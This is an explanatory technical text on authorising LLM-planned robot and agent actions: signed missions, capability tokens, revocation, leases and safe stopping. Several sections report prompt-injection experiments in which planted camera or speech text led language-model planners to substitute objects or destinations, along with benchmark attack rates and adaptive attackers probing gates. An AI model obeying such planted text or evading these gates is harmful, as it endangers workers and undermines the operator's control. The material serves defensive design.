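In AuthGuard-R, the system that Chepuri and Srivastava designed for robots, a program called the mission compiler turns the operator's sentence into structured fields. It may use a language model to suggest them, but fixed rules check their format and the operator has to confirm the result. If a field is ambiguous, such as "the office" in a building with several, the compiler prompts the operator to clarify it. The operator then signs the fields with a private key. The system keeps the original sentence as an explanation, but only the fields control the robot.

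For Omar's batch, the mission could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Mission and version | 417, version 1 |
| Robot | The cell's arm, by its device identity |
| Issuer | Omar |
| Task | "Load the pump housings from the tray into fixture 2" |
| Actions | Pick, place |
| Objects | Pump housings, at most 12 |
| Regions | Pick from the tray; place in fixture 2 |
| Limits | Speed up to 150 mm/s; grip force 20–30 N |
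| Conditions | Production mode; gripper empty before a pick and holding a housing before a place |
| Expiry | 14:30 today |
| Nonce | A number used only once |
| Approval | One operator |

The limits are tighter than those of the task agent role, which allows 200 mm/s and 40 N. If Omar signed a mission with a speed of 250 mm/s, the role would still limit the planner to 200 mm/s. AuthGuard-R's procedure has no role check, so the cell's gateway has to add one. The gateway should also compare the mission with the role table when Omar signs it. Otherwise, he may discover a conflict halfway through the batch.

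Any change to the mission needs a new version and a new signature. If fixture 2 really breaks, Omar can sign version 2 with fixture 1 as the destination, and the gateway marks version 1 as superseded. This lets the gateway refuse a change that comes from a note but accept the same change when Omar signs it.

### The gateway's checks, in order

1. The normaliser converts the planner's output, which may be a tool call, a piece of code or free text, into a record with fixed fields. They include the action, the object, the start and destination, the numeric values and the source of each value. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the gateway rejects the command or asks for clarification. It must not replace an object it doesn't recognise with the nearest one it does.
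2. The gateway verifies the mission token, which contains the mission, the signature and the operator's certificate. It also checks the format and the expiry time.
3. It looks up the mission in a registry and rejects the command if the mission is complete, revoked or superseded. The nonce lets it recognise an old mission that somebody presents again.
4. It compares the robot named in the mission with the arm's own trusted identity. A mission for a small service robot should not work on a stronger arm that happens to understand the same commands.
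5. It checks that the action belongs to Π_M(x, t), the mission's authorised set for the current state and time.
6. If the action is risky enough to need more than one person's approval, it checks that the approvals exist.
7. It updates the mission's state, for example the number of housings placed, and accepts the command. It logs every decision, including rejections, with a reason.

Step 5 combines several smaller checks:

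a ∈ Π_M(x, t) ⟺ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ

Each C is one condition. The action, object and regions must be on the signed lists, the numbers must be in range, the conditions on the state must hold, and each protected field must have an acceptable source. A command that fails any condition is rejected. A mission can list alternatives, such as two fixtures that are both allowed, but the operator has to sign them.

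Passing all seven steps does not yet move the arm. The controller executes action a only if

Exec(x, a, t) = G_A(x, a, t) ∧ G_S(x, a) = 1,

where G_A is this authorisation gate's decision and G_S is the safety gate's. Chepuri and Srivastava put authorisation first, so that the system spends no effort on the safety of a command it will refuse anyway. If the authorisation gate crashes, the controller must not fall back on the planner's raw output.

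Each record in the log includes a digest of the one before, so altering an old record changes every later digest. Somebody could still delete the whole log or replace it with a new one, so the gateway needs to periodically store the latest digest somewhere else.

### Where each value came from

AuthGuard-R gives every value a provenance label that records its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera, a retrieved document or the model. The label doesn't indicate whether the value is correct. Each field has a list of acceptable sources. An operator may set a destination and a trusted sensor may update the arm's position, but text in a camera image may only describe the scene.

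This adds little for the destination in the cell, because the signed list excludes fixture 1 no matter who suggests it. It matters more for conditions on the state. If "place" requires a housing in the gripper, that fact should come from the gripper's sensor, not from the planner's description of an image.

Values are hard to label by source once a language model has processed them, because the model combines everything it has read and its output does not show which input a value came from. In Chepuri and Srivastava's experiments, the test program could assign correct labels because it had planted the instructions itself, but a gateway in real use lacks that information.

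*AgentCap* offers a practical substitute by recording the values that each source has supplied. When the agent calls a tool with a protected argument, such as the recipient of a payment, the policy engine rejects a value that appears only in untrusted sources. It accepts the recipient if the user also named them. This works well for names and account numbers but poorly for coordinates, which a robot calculates from images instead of receiving from a user. In the cell, the planner should name a tray slot and let trusted software look up its coordinates.

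### An accepted and a rejected command

At 13:40 the planner requests permission to place housing 4 in fixture 2 at 120 mm/s, releasing it 4 mm above the fixture. The gateway accepts the request. The planner then picks housing 5, and the camera captures a note that fixture 2 is out of service. The planner requests the same motion with fixture 1 as the destination.

| Check | Housing 4 to fixture 2 | Housing 5 to fixture 1 |
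|---|---|---|
| Roles of Omar and the planner | Pass | Pass; both may use either fixture |
| Token, registry and robot | Pass | Pass |
| Action and object | Pass | Pass |
| Destination | Pass | Fail; the mission lists only fixture 2 |
| Numeric limits, time and state | Pass | Would pass |
| Safety gate | Pass | Would pass |
| Result | The arm moves | The gateway rejects the command |

The planner receives the reason for the rejection and can ask Omar about the fixture, but the arm is still holding housing 5. The role table lets the planner place housings only in the fixtures, so it cannot return this one to the tray. AuthGuard-R allows a few pre-authorised emergency actions, such as stopping, moving to a marked safe position and asking for help. The cell's access administrator should also add the tray as a permitted destination in the role, and Omar should include it in his missions, so that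 the planner can safely put a housing back after a rejection.

### Why the planner cannot widen its mission

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that a planner cannot enlarge its own authority, whatever it outputs. The gate takes the set of permitted actions, Π_M, from the verified mission and accepts only actions in that set. The planner could change the set only by changing the mission, which requires a new signature from the operator. Every accepted action therefore lies within the mission, and so does the job as a whole.

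The proof requires nothing of the planner, which may be completely under an attacker's control. It requires a good deal of everything else:

- The mission must express what the operator meant. In an early test, a robot was meant to return to base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the mission left out this condition. The gate accepted a return that nobody wanted, because the mission permitted it. It rejected the same action once the missing condition was in place.
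- The normalised record must match what the robot will do. If a parsing error gives two different tool calls the same record, the gateway may approve one while the robot runs the other.
- The estimate of the state must be right. A robot whose software reports Room 101 while it stands in Room 103 can pass every check in the wrong room. In the cell, the same would happen if somebody swapped the two fixtures without updating their recorded positions.
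- The registry must not forget. If a technician restores the gateway from an old backup, a finished mission may look active again, although a short expiry time limits the damage.
- Nobody may steal the operator's key, tamper with the gate or reach the controller by another route.

Modern signatures are very hard to forge, so the first three assumptions, which cryptography doesn't help with, are presumably the most likely to fail in a plant.

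An attacker can also do harm using only commands authorised for the mission. A false warning may cause the planner to request repeated stops. The gateway accepts them all because the role always permits stopping, so the batch is never finished.

### How AuthGuard-R performed

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested the gates without a language model. They wrote 7 legitimate actions and 11 unauthorised ones that broke no physical safety rule, including wrong destinations, wrong objects, excessive parameters and reused missions. A safety gate alone let all 11 unauthorised actions through. With both gates, the system rejected all 11 and accepted all 7 legitimate actions.

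The first result was certain in advance because the test used actions chosen so that the safety gate would pass them. It illustrates that a safe action can be unauthorised, but doesn't measure how often this matters. Seven legitimate actions is also a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from real work, a gateway that wrongly rejects a third of valid commands could still accept all seven.

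The second test used language models as the planner. Each model received a signed task and an observation, such as text from a camera or a speech transcript, intended to change the task. The test covered six kinds of change, with ten trials of each. In one version the planted text followed fixed templates, and in the other a second copy of the model rewrote it based on how the planner had responded.

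| Planner | Planted text | Planner followed it | Gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed templates | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed templates | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

Across the 240 trials, the planners followed an unauthorised change 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. The count excludes cases where the model ignored the planted text, so those cases are not treated as successes for the gate.

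The planners' results are more informative than the gate's. With the fixed templates, one model followed the planted text in 18% of trials and the other in 83%. Even the more resistant model accepted a substituted object in all ten trials that tested substitution. A facility that relied on its planner to resist such text could therefore lose most of its protection by switching models. The gate's perfect score mostly confirms that the program compares fields correctly, since each action contradicted a field specified in the mission.

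Both planners are small models, and a stronger one might resist more of these changes or find harmful plans that stay within the mission. The test also ended at the gate's decision, without a simulator, ROS 2 system or physical robot, so it gives no information about parsing errors or wrong position estimates in practice.

### Passing part of a task to another agent

If the planner hands some of the housings to a helper agent, the helper needs authority of its own. Under attenuated delegation in AgentCap, which was built for software tools, a child token τ′ is valid under its parent τ only if

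a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. Suppose the planner's token covers 12 placements in fixture 2 until 14:30, with d = 2. It can give a helper 5 placements until 14:00 with d = 1. The helper can pass on at most 5, and the agent after that can pass on nothing. Before accepting a command, the gateway follows the chain back to the original token and checks every signature, limit and revocation on the way.

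The rule compares each child token only with its parent, so the gateway still has to count all the helpers' placements against the mission's total. The resource also has to stay the same, so the planner cannot use a token for the whole tray to give a helper access to only the left half. The gateway would have to issue separate tokens for the two halves from the start.

The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some of the data they read contain planted instructions. Across 949 attacked cases, AgentCap cut the share of successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o as the agent, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the share of tasks the agents completed was 3 to 12 percentage points lower with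 AgentCap than without it. Each setting ran only once.

Some of the remaining attacks targeted only the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot detect. The others exploited arguments the policy had not protected or data fields it had not labelled. These gaps are the software counterpart of the missing battery condition. The checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

### Who writes the narrow permissions

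Omar can confirm one mission per batch because his batches are similar. An office assistant may get fifty different requests a day, and few people would fill in a form for each. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead reads the user's request and writes permission rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The model proposes updates to these rules as the agent gathers more information.

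A model that reads untrusted data might propose a harmful policy update, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval. In the cell, narrowing "fixtures 1 and 2" to "fixture 2" would take effect automatically, but adding fixture 1 back later would need approval.

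Progent can also combine the task's rules with a fixed generic policy, which could define the role. Progent applies the generic policy first, and that policy's explicit decisions are final. If it explicitly allows placing in fixture 1, the rules for today's task cannot forbid it. A plant that defines the role this way should therefore write it as a list of prohibitions and leave everything else to the task's rules.

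With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. These figures come from a deliberately weak setting that approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little work. Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within what the task needs, such as one that steers the agent towards a particular product among valid options.

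*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on handwritten policies being correct and complete, and that planted text may cause an update that loosens those policies. The solver addresses the second objection as long as someone competent decides whether to allow each expansion. The first objection applies to every system in this section.

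AgentCap's evaluation also ran Progent on the same 949 attacked cases, and Progent let more attacks through. When there was no attack, Progent's agents completed 68% of tasks, against 78% for AgentCap, because the rules its model generated often omitted legitimate arguments and so blocked them. The comparison somewhat favours AgentCap, because its developers wrote their policies by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, while Progent had to generate its rules on the spot. Handwritten rules are still realistic for a robot cell with a few recurring jobs.

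*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. Resources form a tree. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days, and permission for a month covers all its days. For each call, the application determines which permissions are needed, and AC4A allows the call only if the agent's permissions cover all of them. In the demonstration, an agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or create an event in June. The same permissions applied whether the agent used a programming interface or a web page.

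This would suit a cell where several skills can reach the same fixture, since one permission for the fixture would cover them all. However, AC4A cannot yet express numeric conditions such as a grip force below 30 N, and its permissions last until somebody removes them. Its evidence is two demonstrations, a noughts-and-crosses game and a flight booking, with no measured attack rate.

| | AuthGuard-R | AgentCap | Progent | AC4A |
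|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the narrow permission | Operator signs a mission | Developer's policy, applied to each call | Language model, with approval for expansions | User, with optional help from a model |
| What it covers | One task on one robot | One action on one resource | Tools and their arguments | Part of a resource, by any route |
| Numeric limits | On any parameter | On calls and lifetime | On any argument | None yet |
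| When it ends | On expiry, completion or revocation | After a short time or a set number of calls | With the task | When the user removes it |
| Tested on | Symbolic robot commands | Software tools | Software tools | Software tools and web pages |

The results for the last three only partly apply to robots. Their checks use account names and email addresses, which either match a rule or don't, while checks on a robot would have to use objects and positions detected by sensors, whose readings contain errors.

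### A test on a simulated arm

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), from the group that also built AEROS, came closer to a real machine. It put two checks between an agent and a simulated robot. The first, admission, determines whether the agent may request a skill at all in the current environment. The second, the policy guard, checks the details of the request, including force, speed and location. It can allow the request, deny it, pass it to a person or modify it, for example by reducing the grip force where people are present. The two stages resemble a role and a mission, except that the rules describe the environment and no operator signs a task. An instruction to use the wrong fixture would therefore pass if both fixtures were permitted.

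Qin and colleagues compared their framework with five alternatives in the Gazebo simulator, using a UR5e, a six-joint arm, on a mobile base. Two of the alternatives imitated AutoRT and RoboGuard, published systems that filter a robot's plans before execution. The researchers ran 200 trials with each of five random seeds. Each trial used one of six skills and one of four environments, chosen at random. Half the trials included an unauthorised request, such as one for a forbidden zone. The rest included a problem during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming close.

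| Method | Unauthorised requests stopped | Problems detected during execution | Unsafe execution continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Full framework | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

The last three methods stopped the same share of unauthorised requests because they used the same admission and policy checks. The framework blocked 490 unauthorised requests, let 17 through and rejected none of the 493 authorised ones. Real rules would probably reject some authorised requests, since every request in the simulation was clearly either permitted or forbidden.

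Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both checks, and their logs confirm it. Those 17 requests passed both because the rules failed to catch registered skills being used outside the environments where they were permitted. Routing every command through a gateway, as the cell does, is therefore necessary, but it does not ensure that the rules catch every forbidden command.

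The experiment also gives some support for combining a broad check with a narrow one. In a separate run, the full framework stopped 97.2% of unauthorised requests. The share fell to 50.9% without admission and to 56.7% without the policy guard, so each check caught many requests that the other missed. The exact shares depend on which violations the simulation included. Together the two checks took less than a microsecond, though messages between ROS 2 programs would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds per call.

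The detection rate of 61.3% needs more caution because the simulated monitor detected each problem with a preset probability instead of interpreting real sensor data. Qin and colleagues set that probability at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment. These values average 0.6, so the result largely reflects the probabilities they chose. The monitor detected a person coming close in only 24.8% of cases, mainly because it watched for people only in the environment designated as shared. The plant would need a detection rate measured with its own sensors for the cell, where Omar may reach into the tray after the gateway has correctly accepted a pick.

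## Withdrawing permission while the machine is moving

A pick takes about four seconds, and Omar may reach into the tray, cancel the mission or switch the cell to setup mode while the arm is moving. The command can also go out of date before the arm starts, while it waits in a queue or for somebody's confirmation. A command that was valid when the gateway approved it can therefore be out of date by the time the gateway sends it, and can become forbidden during the motion.

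Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In the classic case, a program checks a file and somebody swaps the file before the program opens it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied the flaw in language-model agents on 66 realistic tasks. They rewrote prompts, monitored external state for changes, and merged the check and the use into a single tool call. Together these measures cut the rate of such flaws in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

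### Where the last check has to run

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi et al., 2026) gives the example of a planner that decides to restart a conveyor. The language model needs about a second, and an operator may then have to confirm the proposal. Meanwhile, somebody pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still well formed when it arrives, and it could start the conveyor while that person's hands are on it.

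One analysis of a workshop's event log measured how often a machine's state changes while a decision waits. If the planner decided at random moments while a machine was idle, the state changed within a minute in less than 1% of cases. If it decided at the moment the machine became idle, the state changed within a minute in 14% of cases and within an hour in 43%. Other plants will have different rates, but long waits for approval carry some risk.

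A gateway usually checks a copy of the machine's state that lags behind the original, so even a second check just before sending a command can miss a recent change. In one experiment, an emulated controller owned the line's state and ran its program every 10 milliseconds. The researchers paused the line shortly after submitting each restart command. Although the gateway rechecked its copy, 567 of 1,100 commands took effect on a paused line. None did when the controller itself checked the state in the same program cycle that started the conveyor. The share of about half depends on when the researchers chose to pause the line, so it is less useful than the finding that the gateway could miss pauses written anywhere from a few milliseconds to over 100 milliseconds after submission.

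The controller's check can still miss a pause that has already ended. If Omar pauses the arm, moves a housing and resumes, the controller finds everything running and may execute an old pick command for a slot that is now empty. In the experiment, a controller that checked only the current state executed 285 of 1,000 commands after such an interruption. D'Agati and colleagues therefore attach to each command the version number of the state the planner used. The controller refuses the command if its own version number has since advanced. With this check, it refused all 1,000 commands.

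Version numbers can also block valid commands. If the number advances with every update in the plant, the chance of a false refusal is roughly λΔ, where λ is the number of updates per second and Δ is the time between the first check and the last. At 100 updates per second and a delay of 6 milliseconds, that is 60%. The measured rate at 100 updates per second was 64%. A number that advanced only when a relevant condition became true or false caused no false refusals. The cell's version number should therefore change only when a hand enters or leaves the tray, not with each new sensor reading.

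A stop command must never fail a check of this kind. The system accepts stops regardless of their age or the state of the line, and each stop cancels earlier commands for the same machine. This cancellation reduced the number of restart commands sent after the stop from 238 out of 330 to none.

All of these tests used software controllers, and the zeros follow from the design. The method also needs a controller that can compare version numbers, and the cell's fifteen-year-old controller can't. With that controller, the gateway has to make the last check, which leaves a short gap.

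### Usage control

Even a perfect permission check at the start of a pick does not cover the next four seconds. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu point out that classic access control, including RBAC, checks permission only before access begins. They propose usage control, in which the system can keep checking for as long as the use lasts.

The decision depends on three kinds of requirement, and the system can test each of them before or during use:

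- Authorisations concern the user and the object. In the cell, Omar's mission must still be active.
- Obligations are things the user has to do, such as holding down an enabling switch while the arm moves.
- Conditions concern the surroundings, for example whether the gate is closed.

If A(t), B(t) and C(t) mean that the authorisations, obligations and conditions hold at time t, a motion from t₁ to t₂ stays permitted only if

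A(t) ∧ B(t) ∧ C(t) for every t from t₁ to t₂.

A role check alone tests only part of A, and only at t₁. In the model, using a permission can also change the attributes that later decisions depend on, so placing a housing can reduce how many more the mission allows.

Park and Sandhu had digital content such as e-books and music in mind, and their model does not specify how to enforce permissions. A music player can go silent as soon as it loses permission, but a robot arm will still have momentum and may be holding a casting.

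A system can also narrow an agent's permissions without revoking them all. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* extends usage control to cover how much freedom to act the current evidence still justifies. For instance, if the cell's object detector failed, the planner could lose permission to "pick" but keep permission to read the arm's status.

### Leases, and commands already under way

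One way to keep permission current is to grant it as a lease, which lapses unless its holder renews it. Boston Dynamics uses leases on Spot, its four-legged robot. According to the company's *Lease Service*, only one program at a time can own the robot, or a part of it such as the arm. The owner has to keep sending a signal, or the lease becomes stale and another program may acquire it. A person can also forcibly take the lease. Each new lease has a higher number, and the robot rejects commands that carry an older lease's number.

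*NavGPT-3* (2026), a robot navigation system, uses a similar number that increases whenever a permission ends or is transferred. As a result, waypoints the planner queued before a pause can't move the robot afterwards.

If an agent holds several leases, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) requires each action to be valid under one lease by itself. Otherwise, an agent with one lease for fast motion over the tray and another for slow motion near the bench could combine them and move fast near the bench.

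Ending a lease doesn't stop work that another component has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a shutdown in which the agent's task is cancelled, its token revoked and its process ended, but a remote worker still carries out a message from a queue. In their tests, cancellation alone did not prevent these late effects, and blocking them required a barrier at the component that produces them. Their proof covers authority in software, and they treat the end of physical motion as a separate matter.

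The 2026 survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports a 2022 finding by Deng and colleagues that secured nodes in ROS 2, a robot middleware, could keep their access after their certificates were revoked. A plant should therefore not rely on revoking the planner's certificate to stop an arm.

### Execution-bound authorisation for an excavator

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) traces a permission from approval to the end of a stop. The study simulated a 30-tonne excavator that can swing its upper body and change the angles of its boom, arm and bucket. An operator approves a site for dumping soil and may close it at any time. The bucket begins to empty 11.3 seconds after the motion starts, so the operator has time to close the site while a full load is in the air.

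The planner proposes an action, consisting of a skill, a destination, a target and a speed. Trusted software converts it into an exact motion for the four joints. The gateway compares the action with the operator's mission, and a separate program checks the motion against the machine's limits. If both accept, the gateway issues a lease that is good for one use:

L = MAC(n, r, H(a), H(T), H(x₀), H(M), C, B, t₀, tₑ)

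MAC is a message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the gateway's secret key can produce. H is a digital fingerprint. The lease ties together the action a, the motion T, the machine's state x₀ at approval, the mission M, and the operator's revocable capability token C. It also contains a single-use number n, the request's identity r, the permitted drift B, and the times of issue and expiry.

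AuthGuard-R ties a command to a mission. This lease also identifies the exact motion, so an attacker who has approval for one dump can't reuse it for another, even if the mission allows both.

At dispatch, the gateway blocks any change to the mission or the token while it goes through five steps:

1. It verifies the lease's tag and expiry, and confirms that nobody has used the lease before.
2. It checks that the action, motion, approval snapshot and current mission match the fingerprints.
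3. It checks again that the action is authorised now.
4. It measures the joints and checks that they have not drifted too far.
5. It marks the lease as used, logs the decision and sends the motion.

Step 4 needs a tolerance because a loaded machine rarely stays exactly where it was. Each joint j must satisfy

|uⱼ − uⱼ(0)| ≤ ρ,

where uⱼ is its measured angle and uⱼ(0) is the angle at which the approved motion begins. To set ρ, the software finds the smallest margin to a joint or cylinder limit at 81 points in each phase of the motion, converts cylinder margins into angles, and subtracts a reserve for the stretches between the points. The result was 0.096 to 0.115 radians, or about 5.5 to 6.6 degrees.

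Once the machine starts moving, a supervisor checks every 10 milliseconds whether the permission is still valid and whether the joints are within the tolerance ρ of their planned positions. If either check fails, the supervisor ends the permission and requests a planned stop. The machine needs a new lease to continue, even if the operator reopens the site a moment later.

During the stop, each joint follows a fifth-degree polynomial. Its six coefficients are set so that the motion starts at the joint's current position, speed and acceleration and ends at a chosen position with zero speed and acceleration. The software tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds and uses the shortest that stays within the limits on joints, cylinders, oil flow and acceleration. If the bucket would end up tipped too far, the stop also curls it back to keep the soil in.

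### Tests at the gateway

Heydari Shahna and colleagues ran 672 test cases, made up of 552 attacks and 120 harmless commands. The full method allowed no unauthorised dispatch and admitted every harmless command.

They also tested a gate that made every check at approval, but at dispatch confirmed only that the lease was genuine, unexpired and unused. It let through 120 unauthorised commands because somebody had withdrawn the permission, replaced the mission or target, or changed the machine's state after approval. Every approval was correct when the gate gave it, so these failures are a clear example of the check-to-use gap.

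Another gate repeated all the checks but required the machine's state to be exactly the same as at approval. It stopped every attack but also rejected 24 of the 120 harmless commands because the tool had moved 4 millimetres, which was within the permitted 10. In the loaded simulations, all 52 delayed dispatches showed some drift, so a gate requiring an exact match would have refused every one.

The perfect score calls for some caution because forty-eight of the attacks could not have produced an unauthorised dispatch under any gate, and the researchers wrote the attack types themselves. A more demanding test used automated attackers that saw the gate's decisions and adjusted their next attempts. All 5,120 of their attempts against the full method failed, but they defeated every other design except the one that required equality.

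### Closing the site in mid-motion

In the next experiment, the operator closed the site at ten times, from 0.8 to 17.3 seconds after the motion started. Testing each time with four kinds of digging gave 40 runs per method.

Without supervision, the excavator carried on and dropped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil in the closed site, the largest full load in the study. With supervision and the planned stop, the maximum fell to 0.33 cubic metres. The supervised excavator dropped nothing if the site closed before dumping began. If the site closed during dumping, no gateway could stop the soil that was already falling, and the planned stop released at most 0.12 cubic metres more.

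The researchers compared this planned stop with a simpler one, in which the controller freezes the commanded position as soon as permission ends. The table gives the worst value for each type of stop.

| Measure | Frozen position | Planned stop |
|---|---|---|
| Soil dropped in the closed site | 0.24 m³ | 0.33 m³ |
| Peak swing torque, as a share of the nominal limit | 102% | 74% |
| Back-swing | 24.9° | 0.05° |
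| Time to settle | 6.3 s | 2.1 s |

Freezing kept more soil in the bucket because the bucket stopped tipping sooner. But the upper body of a 30-tonne machine can't stop instantly. When the site closed during the swing, the drive ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the machine overshot and swung back by almost 25 degrees. The planned stop avoided this by slowing the machine gradually.

The first row comes from closures during dumping and the other three from closures during the swing. A designer could therefore freeze the bucket during a dump and use the planned stop during a swing, although the study didn't test that combination.

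During the gradual stop, the machine turned up to 33 degrees further, a drawback that the table doesn't include. A bucket 8 metres from the centre of rotation would travel about 4.6 metres in that arc. The checks on the stop cover the machine's own limits, but not people or trucks in its path. On a busy site, a short, violent stop might be safer.

These results come entirely from simulation. The most important simplification is that the simulated machine paused while the software computed the stop, which took a median of 142 milliseconds. A real excavator would keep moving and pouring during that time, so the computed stop would begin from a position the machine had already left. Real software would have to predict where the machine will be, or keep a stop ready in advance. For comparison, the cell's arm at 200 mm/s would travel about 30 millimetres during 10 milliseconds of detection and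 142 milliseconds of computation.

The guarantee also depends on the search finding an acceptable stop. It did so in all 56 runs that used a planned stop, 16 of them without the curl of the bucket, but the formal result does not cover cases where the search fails. Like AuthGuard-R's proof, the study also assumes that attackers have no direct route to the actuators, in this case the hydraulic valves.

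### Every physical permission needs a way to stop

When an administrator withdraws permission to move a machine, someone also has to decide what the machine does next, whereas withdrawing permission to read a file only requires deleting one entry. The right choice depends on what the machine is doing at the time, and cutting its power is often the wrong one. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that Spot drops if its motors lose power abruptly. The company's *E-Stop Service* therefore offers a second setting, in which the robot tries to stop and sit down before the power goes off.

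Many ROS 2 arms have a version of the excavator's problem. By default, the standard controller for planned arm motions freezes the current position when somebody cancels a motion. ROS's *Decelerate on cancel* notes that this can trigger faults or cause wear at high speed, and describes an option that slows each joint steadily. For a joint moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a,

t = |v| / a and d = v × t / 2,

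where t is the stopping time and d is the angle the joint still covers. A joint at 1 radian per second with a deceleration of 5 radians per second squared needs 0.2 seconds and 0.1 radians. If the gripper is 0.8 metres from that joint, it travels another 8 centimetres.

The option is new, and an engineer has to turn it on. ROS's *Package Summary* dates it to April 2026 in three release lines and does not list it for the older Humble release. If the arm doesn't report its joint speeds, the controller goes back to freezing. Nobody can change the settings while the controller is running, which helps here because the planner can't either.

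For the cell, the designers should choose a stop for each stage of a skill before the planner may request that skill. This is one reasonable starting point:

| When permission ends | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| The gripper is empty | Slows the arm and holds its position |
| The arm is carrying a housing | Slows the arm, holds its position and keeps the gripper closed |
| The housing is partly in the fixture | Stops the downward motion and keeps the gripper closed until a person decides |
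| The arm is pressing on something unexpected | Relieves the pressure and backs away a short distance |

When the planner loses its permission while the machine is moving, the controller needs its own standing permission to stop the machine safely and hold any load. Holding a casting in the air takes motor torque and grip force, so if the gateway cancelled every command on revocation, the machine would drop the casting. The stop also has to work when the planner has crashed or the network is down. Boston Dynamics advises programs to send Spot short-lived commands and keep renewing them, so that the robot stops by itself if the program fails.

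Even with preparation, the arm still covers some distance while it stops. Combining the two formulas above gives d = v²/(2a) for a joint moving forwards, so doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. The planner's speed limit for the arm near the bench therefore also determines how much the right to withdraw permission protects Omar.

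## Speed, force and workspace limits that no role can lift

Stopping the arm protects Omar only if something detects that he is in the way. The role table and the mission don't include his position, so other equipment has to measure it and act regardless of the planner's permissions.

A command can be safe but unauthorised, or the reverse, as two trips by the arm's wheeled base show. In the first, Omar's mission specifies storage bay 3, but the planner misreads a label and requests bay 5. The aisle is empty, so only the mission check can stop the trip. In the second, the mission does specify bay 5, but Omar steps out from behind a pallet one metre ahead, and only a distance measurement can stop the base. Chepuri and Srivastava's rule that two gates must both accept a command covers both trips, provided that the safety gate keeps measuring while the base moves.

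### The layers beneath the gateway

| Layer | What it compares | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Command clamp | A requested number with a fixed range | Reduces or rejects the number |
| Safety filter | The requested motion with the estimated surroundings | Substitutes the nearest safe motion |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The distance to a person with the distance needed to stop | Slows or stops the robot |
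| Force limit | Measured force or motor torque with a maximum | Stops the arm or lets it give way |
| Protected zone | The position of the arm or a person with a boundary | Stops the arm |

Clamps and filters usually run as ordinary software. They catch many bad commands with little overhead, but a bug or an intruder can disable them. The other three belong in a safety controller, a separate computer that typically runs every check on two processors and stops the robot if the results differ.

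A suitable force limit depends on what touches the person. A force of 30 newtons produces a pressure of 0.1 megapascals through a flat pad of 3 square centimetres, but 10 megapascals through an edge of 3 square millimetres. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, therefore limits pressure and speed as well as force, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). If the planner is allowed to swap the gripper for a screwdriver, a force limit that was safe for the gripper may become unsafe without any change in permissions.

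The safety controller needs its own sensors and wiring, and the planner must have no way to write to it or load a new configuration. The cell's zones already include no connection between the planner and the safety controller. A one-way link can still let the gateway read why the arm stopped and pass the reason to the planner.

The cell's role table has a weakness here. It lets the safety engineer change the arm's speed, force and workspace limits, so anyone who stole Bram's password could lift them. The plant should keep two sets of limits. The gateway holds the working limits, which Bram can change through his role. The safety controller holds the outer limits, which he can change only at the machine, with the arm stopped and a physical key in the lock. The highest speed the planner can get is then

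v_allowed = min(v_role, v_mission, v_outer).

With limits of 200, 150 and 250 mm/s, the arm can move at no more than 150 mm/s, the lowest of the three. If an intruder gave the planner every role and a mission without a speed limit, the arm still could not exceed 250 mm/s.

### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers complete robot cells from integration to decommissioning, so it applies to whoever builds the example cell.

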